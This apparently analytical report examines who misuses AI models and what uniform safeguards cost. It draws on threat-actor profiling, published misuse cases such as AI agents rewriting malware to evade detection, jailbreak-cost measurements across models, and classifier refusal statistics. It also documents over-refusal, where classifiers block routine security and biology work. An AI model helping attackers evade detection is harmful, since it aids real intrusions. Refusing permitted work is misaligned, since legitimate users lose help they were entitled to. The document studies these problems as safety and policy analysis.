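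Requiring an identity document takes away some of an honest user's privacy and a harmful user's anonymity. Anonymity matters more to a harmful user if somebody could punish them. The requirement should deter a fraudster whose local police would act on a report, but it will do much less to deter a saboteur working for a government, which can also supply false papers. It does make bans harder to evade, because an actor who needs a new document for every account cannot easily open a dozen.

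People who already hold a professional certificate can show it with almost no effort, while anyone else has to study for it or forge it. A hostile professional can therefore show one as easily as an honest professional, and a harmless student faces the same obstacle as a harmful amateur. Certificates are most useful when the developer mainly fears unskilled actors.

A long account history works like good behaviour in the repeated games. Honest users build one by doing their work, while a harmful user has to hold back from misuse. Months of restraint deprive a fraudster of income but may only delay a saboteur.

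This comparison assumes that the person using the account is the one who built up its history. But accounts can be stolen or sold, so a misuse actor can get one without doing the years of honest work behind it. Linking an account to a real name may raise its price, since the seller risks being blamed for what the buyer does, but it doesn't deter a thief. A stolen account may also come with its owner's verified identity and certificate. Requiring several signals therefore makes disguise harder for someone who has to fake each one, but not for someone who steals them all at once, unless the developer also checks that the person using the account is still the one who passed the original checks.

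## Who misuses AI models, and how much is known about them?

In the example with 990 testers and 10 saboteurs, the developer knew how many saboteurs there were, what they wanted and how much they would lose by disguising themselves. A real developer has to estimate all of this. It can draw on profiles of attackers it imagines and reports about attackers AI companies have caught.

### Profiles of imagined attackers

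Developers' safety policies describe attackers loosely. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) compared the policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026. Magic, which builds coding models, is concerned about a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing power. Microsoft refers to a "low-skilled actor" without saying what that actor can do. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker at all. If two developers each report that a model gives attackers little help, they may have different attackers in mind.

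Zhang proposes a common scale that scores six attributes and covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is mainly for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because these developers can't monitor their users or withdraw a model later.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Prompts a model through an existing interface | Achieves what the field thought impossible |
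| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has intuitive mastery of the subject |
| Organizational capacity | One to four people who do everything | An institution of 100 or more |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, long-running facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

Infrastructure has four tiers and the other attributes have five, which allows 12,500 profiles. Zhang took the attributes from earlier analyses, including two by the research organization RAND on the theft of AI models and on biological weapons. The tiers come from research on terrorism, security and how people acquire skills. The main source for the money tiers is a study of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. For time, Zhang used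 272 American terrorism cases, half of which took about three months or more to prepare, and records of how long intruders stay in a computer network before somebody notices them, which was a median of 14 days in 2025. Zhang acknowledges that these two sources measure different phases of an attack. None of these three sources contains data on what people do with AI models.

Two example profiles show why a single label such as "moderately capable" is too crude. One is a radicalized microbiology graduate who works alone and has little money, but has access to a university laboratory and can spend months on a plan. The other is a group of five criminals who have more money and better AI skills, want a quick profit and know little about their targets. The graduate mostly needs help with planning, while the criminals need information, so a test of how much a model helps one is a poor guide to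 how much it helps the other.

Scoring real people consistently may be difficult. Zhang puts the graduate in the second tier of technical sophistication, which is for people who run their own models, but describes someone with hardly any experience beyond consumer chatbots. Two companies scoring the same suspect could easily differ by more than this mismatch.

The scale also leaves out intent. Zhang chose attributes that contribute to an adversary's capacity to cause harm, so the descriptions include the graduate's ideology and the criminals' greed, but the scores don't. In Collins and Brown's network, such a scale might help an operator estimate the number of impostors, but it wouldn't distinguish a malicious adversary from an advertiser, so evidence about intent has to come from actual cases.

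### Espionage, extortion and card fraud

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group appears to have been spying for the Russian state. It sought military drone designs and military and diplomatic intelligence, especially about Ukraine. Anthropic identified more than 20 organizations that the group targeted.

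The group used Claude, Anthropic's model, at every stage, from building target lists to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents checked whether security products recognized the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went unrecognized. This automation takes away much of the time defenders used to gain by learning to recognize an attacker's tool. The human operators mainly stepped in to adjust the agents' instructions.

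A second set of cases involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One of them, a French speaker, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. Claude mostly made the attackers faster. In one case they went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying login tokens from more than 40 organizations, which took about 34 hours.

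The French speaker was also a fraudster, whose online shop sold stolen payment cards with the cardholders' personal details and a map of their addresses. The operator carelessly left a server's address and several access tokens exposed.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on how the company investigates misuse, lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. To identify the espionage group, Anthropic relied on one operator's use of Russian, the group's targets and methods, and public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian hacking group.

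Two details of the extortion cases show why it is hard to sort users into types. The attackers stole AI access keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks, so a criminal was using a victim's account. One attacker also claimed to have collected bug bounties (payments for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies it had broken into and extorted. If that is true, the same person was both a penetration tester and a criminal, and a check of their record as a tester would have found genuine payments.

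### Influence campaigns

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign that worked through people and organizations that seemed independent. The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there but also to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Antoniuk reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) that the Russian group forged supposedly leaked documents with ChatGPT and also had it write scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread so widely that officials denied them. Yet much of the centre's published work was apparently original research by local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians.

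The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, not propaganda, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that these reports helped investigators learn about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level.

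The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Antoniuk reports that about a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished almost 100 of these articles. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the drafts, prepare the pitches and write batches of social media comments, which few people seem to have read. Both groups reached ChatGPT through VPNs, services that hide a user's location.

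OpenAI concluded that both campaigns closely resembled elaborate ones from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier. Both drew their strength from staff, front organizations and patience, which banning the accounts does not remove.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had exposed another Russian campaign in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The operators were promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts based in Israel. According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, the investigation started with AI-generated social media posts, which led to a website of copied academic work and an index that ranked countries in a way that flattered Russia. OpenAI's models hadn't generated the website's content, so if the operators had written their own posts, OpenAI might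 never have noticed the campaign.

### Planned violence

There is much less public evidence on planned violence. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) mention in *AI Security Leaderboard* that lone actors have used models to plan mass shootings and bombings. Such a person could rank near the bottom on all six of Zhang's attributes and still intend to kill many people, so a developer can't assume that actors with little capability intend little harm.

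### Skill and risk among 832 banned accounts

Case studies cannot show how intent, skill and danger are related across many actors. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) made the largest attempt to measure this in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysing 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the actor's profile, the model's contribution to the harm and the actual or potential impact. Because they added the points instead of multiplying them, an inexperienced user who produced a dangerous program without clear intent to use it could still get a substantial score. The score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

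Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, so it explained only about 8% of the variation. The number of different techniques an actor used was no better a guide. The tasks an actor gave the model were more informative. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used the model to develop malware, but only 54 used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network). Those 54 scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. This difference may be partly circular, because the scoring gives activities such as lateral movement a high weight.

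One actor, the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, scored the maximum of 100. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk actors did. It stood out because it had connected Claude to freely available hacking tools and left Claude to carry out most of an attack, including deciding what to do next.

The link between skill and risk could also look weak because of how the accounts entered the sample. Unskilled users come to Anthropic's attention only when they do something alarming, while the most skilled may escape notice however dangerous they are.

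### Why known cases give a poor prior

A developer that acts on a prior needs to know what share of the people sending a given request belong to each type. Shares taken from known cases can be misleading, because some actors are easier to catch than others.

A developer can choose the wrong safeguard if it judges the mix of misusers by those it catches. Suppose it has caught 95 fraudsters and 5 saboteurs, and that it catches half of all fraudsters but only one saboteur in twenty. There are then 190 fraudsters and 100 saboteurs, so the true share of saboteurs is 34%. That is above the one-in-three threshold from the opening example, so the developer should refuse everyone. The 5% share among those caught is far below the threshold and would have led it to answer and monitor instead. These detection rates are invented, and no developer can know its own, because it would have to count the actors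 it missed.

Changes in detection can also be mistaken for changes in the actors. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second. They believe actors are moving towards riskier activities, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

Companies then choose which of the actors they catch to write about. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Guru and colleagues picked their 832 accounts from a larger number of banned ones because investigators had enough detail about them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) has eight case studies, of which four are covert influence operations and three are scams. These proportions may not hold for misuse as a whole. Companies tend to write about dramatic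 actors, but they are more likely to catch careless ones, who are probably less dangerous on average. Since these biases may pull in opposite directions, we can't tell from the reports whether serious actors are more or less common than they appear.

Attribution is another source of error, and a developer that confuses a criminal with a spy also misjudges the intent. OpenAI suggested that the Russian campaign in Latin America was connected to an organization known as Politology or La Compania, but didn't attribute it to a specific group. It did not identify who was behind the Iranian campaign. Cyberattacks are becoming harder to attribute. Investigators used to treat sophistication as a sign that a state was responsible, but Anthropic no longer considers this reliable. Anthropic's report includes what CyberScoop calls an "exploit foundry" run by Chinese undergraduates.

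Other actors are missing because of the model they use. Only one of Anthropic's misuse cases involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable families of models. The safeguards on those models may have worked, or misuse may have gone unnoticed. Nobody monitors people who run open-weight models on their own machines, and these models are becoming more useful to attackers. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that they were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks in 2025, and it found a smaller gap in tests of models released up to February 2026. An actor banned by one company can also move to another, whose safeguards may be easier to defeat. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of defeating safeguards varies more than a hundredfold between models.

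Reports of misuse also leave out honest users. Even with a perfect count of fraudsters and saboteurs, a developer wouldn't know how many penetration testers send the same requests.

The reports can't supply a prior over types, but they are more useful for showing that a type exists. The ShinyHunters cases, for example, show that a criminal can have real bug bounties. A maximin developer can therefore use documented cases to extend its list of types.

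### How a model changes an actor's strength

An actor's capability depends partly on the model it can use. The clearest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute builds cyber ranges, simulated networks on which it tests whether a model can carry out an entire attack alone. Zero Energy is its hardest range, with strong security controls and no planted way in.

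Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Completed runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an earlier range, which simulated a small and weakly defended company, but that it finished in only 3 of 10 attempts.

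On Zhang's scale, $168 and 15.4 hours both fall in the lowest tier, so an impulsive attacker with almost no money could afford the attack. But the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which a member of the public would have to defeat. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The attacker would also need to know how to run such an agent and point it at a target. The test is therefore better evidence of how much of an attack the model can carry out than of how often a novice would succeed against a real company.

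The evidence on biology is less direct because no researcher can let novices try to make a weapon. Zhang summarizes a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley. The researchers gave novices access to several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and compared them with similar novices who could only search the internet. On tasks that tested biosecurity knowledge, the novices with AI were about four times as accurate.

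That is a large effect, but a ratio doesn't show how often the novices were right. An increase from 5% to 20% and one from 20% to 80% are both fourfold. Building a working weapon also takes more than correct answers. Research on past weapons programmes found that a lack of tacit knowledge limited them. People acquire this kind of knowledge through practice and can't easily write it down. In August 2025 OpenAI tested several models on tacit knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and the best, including some open-weight models, scored within five percentage points of its estimate for human experts. Knowing why a culture has died is useful to a novice, but these were written tests and didn't measure whether a novice could then grow another.

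Models may also help actors who are already strong. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help state programmes with moderate resources develop weapons of mass destruction. So a better model may make both weak and strong actors more dangerous without narrowing the gap between them.

### Weak, moderate and strong actors

In Collins and Brown's network, strength is a single number, the count of impostors. A misuse actor's strength combines what the actor already has, what the model adds, and how much of that help gets past the safeguards. For known actors, this strength can be estimated only roughly.

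The Russian espionage group is a strong actor. It has its own malware, operators and targets, and losing its Claude accounts would probably slow it down without stopping it. A weak actor needs a model's help with every step and cannot get past a refusal. The ShinyHunters affiliates seem to be in between, as capable criminals who worked much faster with the model. The Russian influence operators are harder to classify, because they had a strong organization but gained little from the model. They might also be quite helpless in a laboratory, so a label that fits an actor in one area of harm may be wrong in another.

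An actor's label can also become outdated when a new model comes out. An attacker who would have made no progress against Zero Energy with GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have taken over the network in a day with an unprotected GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers should therefore rate each actor together with a particular model and redo the rating for each release.

Placing actors in the middle matters most, because in Collins and Brown's network that is where knowing the adversary's intent can change the best defence. The evidence is also weakest there. Skill, choice of tools and number of techniques did not identify the riskiest of the 832 accounts. The best marker was lateral movement, which a developer can see only once the actor is using the model inside somebody's network.

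## What do safeguards that treat every user as a threat cost?

A developer that can't tell testers from saboteurs can still screen everyone the same way. The best-measured safeguards of this kind are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which check conversations with Claude against written rules on permitted and forbidden content. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where few honest users need the forbidden details.

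Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two early versions of the classifiers. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype for rewards of up to $15,000. None found a single method that made the model answer all ten forbidden questions, but the prototype also refused too many harmless ones. Anthropic then tested a revised version against 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts, and it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, though the rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

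A success rate of 4.4% is low for one attempt, but a misuse actor can keep trying. If attempts succeeded independently, fifty of them would have about a 90% chance of producing at least one success. One answer is seldom enough to build a weapon, so testers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on most or all of the dangerous questions in a field. Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 had eight such questions. The classifiers held for five days, and then four people got answers to all eight, one of them with a method that Anthropic judged universal.

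*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to the 2025 design. It judges each answer together with the question, where the earlier design checked the two separately. A very cheap check of the model's internal activity covers all traffic and sends only about 5.5% to a stronger classifier. The table compares the final version with the 2025 design and two intermediate ones. In the table, a serious weakness means an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

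| Version | Serious weaknesses per million test queries | Share of real traffic refused | Added computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Question and answer judged together | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added compute and an 87% drop in false refusals. The 87% figure compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, which came from a different sample. The table shows a smaller drop of about a third, from 0.073% to 0.05%.

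The gain in protection is also less certain than it looks. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the 2025 design and one in 198,000 against the final version. At the 2025 design's rate, they would have expected about four in the final version, and they would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The drop in the computation required is much too large to be due to chance.

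A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, averaged over all Claude users. Most of them never ask about pathogens or toxins, so the average can be low even if a few users are refused often. If virologists sent one in every 2,000 requests and the classifiers blocked all of those requests, the overall rate would still be 0.05%.

### The price of getting past the safeguards

Developers mostly compare their safeguards with their own earlier ones. Timm and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI instead ran the same attacks against four companies' models in June and July 2026 and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend on queries to find a universal jailbreak. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in one of five fields (chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyber). Software combined known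 techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester chose the combinations for 500 more.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

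The averages divide the cost of the whole search by the number of jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, but must pay to confirm that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues put that cost at $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the field. In biology, however, random search found no universal jailbreak against any of the four models, so even the developers with weaker safeguards seem to have protected the most feared field best.

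All the prices for Grok and Gemini fall in the lowest tier of Zhang's scale of actors' budgets. Spending $14,000 would be a serious expense for a small terrorist cell, but not for a state. Good uniform safeguards are therefore most dependable against actors with little money or patience.

The estimates could be too high or too low. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can work better against well-defended models. But they also assumed an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they counted only the price of queries, while a real attacker would also lose accounts to monitoring. They didn't check whether the dangerous answers were correct.

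FAR.AI has also proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques can reliably get practical help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. The standard requires only defences that other developers have already deployed, and FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that existing defences would fix every weakness it found. It regards the standard as a minimum, so passing doesn't certify that a model is secure. But the standard doesn't limit false refusals. A model that refused every question about chemistry could pass the chemical part, and the leaderboard would rank it as highly as one that refused only the dangerous questions.

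### Harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose

Computer security is harder to screen than weapons chemistry because attackers and defenders do many of the same things. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5, a model it released to the public in June 2026, into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
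| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; bug bounties; writing exploits | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging; installing patches; responding to intrusions; analysing malware | Allow |

The penetration tester in the opening example needs an exploit as proof, so Fable 5's classifiers should block the request even if they work perfectly. Anthropic accepts that this is everyday work for security professionals, but intends to block it until it can better restrict access to people it knows are legitimate.

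Other harmless requests fall inside what Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". Classifiers miss some dangerous requests, so Anthropic sets them to block many requests it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The extra refusals provide some protection, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary usually reaches only harmless material.

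A blocked request to Fable 5 usually goes to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, which may answer it. With this fallback, a false refusal does less harm because the user may still get some help. Programmers who build Fable 5 into their own software have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, blocked requests get no answer.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a support page that also covers the newer Fable 5.1 and 5.2, warns people doing routine security work to expect "high fallback rates". It advises against using the models for professional biology research or drug development. To discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has answered, but only in the categories with the fewest false positives, which include biology but not cybersecurity.

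### How often the safeguards stop legitimate work

Anthropic says fallbacks occur in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions, according to the trade publication CSO. Like the 0.05%, this is an average over all users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports what two companies found when they tested the model. Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in a set of ten tests, mostly on science questions. Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. The real work of a biologist or security team may include many easier questions than these tests do. Still, a safeguard that most users barely notice can evidently be close to a ban in the fields it covers.

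OpenAI's general model is about as strict on difficult security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced tasks, such as chaining several exploits together. Vetted defenders can use the same model without its outer layer of cyber guardrails, but that version responded to only 2%. The model's own training therefore accounts for nearly all the refusals on these tasks, and removing the outer layer helps defenders little. A more permissive model, also reserved for vetted users, responded to 95%. The test didn't cover everyday defence, where GPT-5.6 Sol may well refuse far less.

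Complaints from individual security workers show what kinds of work the classifiers stop, but not how often, because people whose work goes smoothly have little reason to write about it. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, recounts asking Claude for interesting patterns in the new options for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share code. Claude's safeguards blocked the request as a violation of the cyber rules.

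A researcher who runs AppSec Santa, a one-person security publication, asked Claude Code to explain how a worm worked. The worm steals login details from programmers' machines and looks for AI coding assistants, including Claude Code. Claude Code refused, then answered the same question later that day, after Anthropic had verified the researcher. The researcher still considered the refusal correct, because somebody who wanted to copy the worm could have made the same request.

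Both of these cases involved classifiers that Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Its rules for Fable 5 class malware analysis as benign, but the newer classifiers have also stopped work the rules allow. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that in early tests Fable 5 passed routine incident response and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. Incident response is on Anthropic's benign list, so passing it on was an error by the company's own standard. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief found that the term "CVE" often triggered this fallback. CVE numbers identify publicly known flaws, and a defender can hardly discuss patching without them. If such cases are common, the classifiers are reacting more to the subject of a request than to what it would let someone do.

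Anthropic has since narrowed some of its safeguards. It retrained the biology classifier to stop far fewer harmless requests while still catching most harmful and dual-use ones. For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, it promised Claude Code users around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. That figure counts every intervention, so it doesn't show how many of the eliminated interventions were mistakes, or whether more harmful requests now get through. Kelly, writing for a company that sells controls for AI agents, treats it as 60% fewer false positives.

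### Uniform rules that refuse less

A rule can apply to everyone without being as strict as possible. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose that developers ignore what users claim about their purpose and judge the technical content of the request. In their example, a user asks a model to copy files that probably contain passwords and then erase the activity logs. Three leading models refused this task with one introduction and carried out the same task with another, so anyone willing to lie could have chosen the introduction that worked.

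Security experts wrote and labelled a collection of requests, and Linder and colleagues used the disagreements and borderline cases to settle on five properties:

- how much of an attack the model would carry out by answering;
- how much harm that attack could do;
- how much expertise the answer contains;
- how much the answer could improve somebody's defences;
- how often legitimate users make such requests.

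Expertise adds to both the offensive and the defensive value of an answer, because it lets unskilled attackers and defenders do something new. Linder and colleagues measure offensive value for a single answer, since a few capable attackers do most of the damage, but they measure defensive value across all users. A request that honest people make thousands of times a day can therefore be worth answering even if it carries some risk.

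The framework distinguishes between requests that a ban on a whole topic would treat alike. A model that checks code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and one that looks for common security flaws contributes a little. If it also writes an exploit, its contribution is substantial. If it finds targets and runs the exploit against them, it carries out nearly the whole attack. Under rules like these, a model should have no trouble discussing CVE numbers.

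But the framework leaves open how strict a developer should be. A request may be useful for several different attacks, and Linder and colleagues let the developer either average the possible harms or take the worst, so the developer must still choose between acting on a prior and maximin. The last property is itself a kind of prior, because a request that honest users rarely make is more likely to come from an attacker. The framework is also not enough on its own against attackers who split a job into small, innocent-looking requests, as Linder and colleagues acknowledge. And it must give the tester and the saboteur in the opening example the same answer, since they send the same words.

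OpenAI responded to this problem in August 2025 by introducing safe completions with GPT-5. This method trains models to be as helpful as they can within safety limits on what they write. Earlier training had mostly taught models to decide from the request whether to comply in full or refuse. Asked about the web server, a model trained with the new method might explain the type of flaw and how to repair it, but not write the program that exploits it. That would probably satisfy the shop's own developers, but the penetration tester, who has to show the client proof, would get only part of what the job requires.

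Partial answers can be better than refusal even when the developer knows nothing about its users. In the earlier example with 990 testers and 10 saboteurs, suppose a partial answer gives each tester 60% of the 1-point benefit and lets each saboteur do 10% of the 200-point harm. The developer then gains 594 − 200 = 394 points, compared with zero from refusing everyone and 491 from the test that a fifth of the saboteurs passed. The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's fallback to a weaker model.

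These invented figures depend heavily on how skilled the saboteurs are. Once a partial answer lets them do about 30% of the harm, the developer should go back to refusing everyone. Limiting detail therefore works best against the least capable actors. It can also fail if users combine several partial answers.

### The restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government went much further than any of these safeguards. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work. On 12 June the government prohibited all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it was disabling both models for all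 customers. It later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so an order that applied only to foreign nationals became a ban on everybody.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, attackers could still get almost all of the same help elsewhere, but the ban took away a model that Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

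Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but it had outside support. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research. Stamos said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the government's action. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders can't judge any evidence the government didn't disclose.

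The maximin argument for the ban considers only the worst outcome. One successful bypass shows that others may exist, and the model behind the safeguards can find and exploit flaws better than all but the best human experts. A government that reasons this way would therefore withdraw the model, however minor the known bypass. Anthropic replied that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop essentially all new releases of leading models.

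On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers that the administration had approved. OpenAI had concluded that the model didn't cross its own risk threshold, though it conceded that there might be unforeseen risks, and it objected to making such a process permanent. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that officials were choosing companies one by one without any law or oversight.

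On the same day, the government allowed a short list of known US organizations to use Mythos 5, the less protected version, again. The public regained Fable 5, the more protected version, five days later, on 1 July. Anthropic had meanwhile added a classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which is a serious drawback given that weaker models already provide what it is meant to withhold.

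## How do developers find out who their users are, and at what price?

Uniform safeguards block the penetration tester because the developer doesn't know who is asking. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), Evžen Wybitul proposes letting users unlock dual-use answers by proving who they are. Experts would sort sensitive content into categories, and the developer would choose a credential for each. In the paper's biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.

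The restrictions have to cover some innocent questions, because an attacker can break a harmful question into harmless-looking parts. A model should refuse to explain how to alter a virus so that the immune system misses it, but it may well tell a student part of the same knowledge, such as which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. Wybitul would have the model refuse these partial questions by default, so that an attacker would need a credential instead of clever phrasing. When the system is unsure which category an answer belongs to, it could let the answer through but keep a more detailed log.

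Identity services charge a one-time fee of less than $2 per user. To estimate the inconvenience, Wybitul imagines a badly calibrated system that demands verification for every question about pathogens, and calculates that it would affect 0.85% of queries. Wybitul considers that tolerable because early classifiers wrongly refused about 0.5%. Anthropic's newer classifiers refuse only 0.05% of traffic, however, so the imagined system would affect 17 times as many queries as they refuse. It would stop a biologist who has the certificate only once, but a student without one every time.

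Wybitul argues that verification need not make anyone worse off if the developer demands it only for requests it would otherwise refuse. Honest users can then accept the refusal, as they do now, or get verified. This is right about honest users, but safety suffers unless the check keeps out nearly all harmful users, which Wybitul assumes strict enough requirements would do. In the earlier example with 990 testers and 10 saboteurs, if half the saboteurs got through, a developer that helped everyone who passed would do worse than one that refused everyone.

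The paper acknowledges several other limits. Some harmless work may require dangerous knowledge, so no category could separate the two. Some countries don't issue the necessary certificates. Classifiers will put some answers in the wrong category, and a system that links names to questions could become a tool of surveillance. Nobody had tested any of the proposed ways of sorting answers for this purpose. In one of them, the developer moves each field's sensitive knowledge into a separate module inside the model and monitors when that module activates. An attacker who kept the module inactive to avoid detection would also be unable to use the knowledge in it.

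### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic and OpenAI now run verification programmes for computer security. Until October 2026 Anthropic had two: Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to the Mythos models, and the original Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on weaker models for vetted teams. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a single programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1. According to the same announcement, the safeguards on Anthropic's public models "block most cyber work".

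The table summarizes the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's guide for applicants.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits and offensive tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
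| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Main evidence | Proof of identity and a description of the work | Proof of an established testing team | Proof of authority to test such systems, and of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
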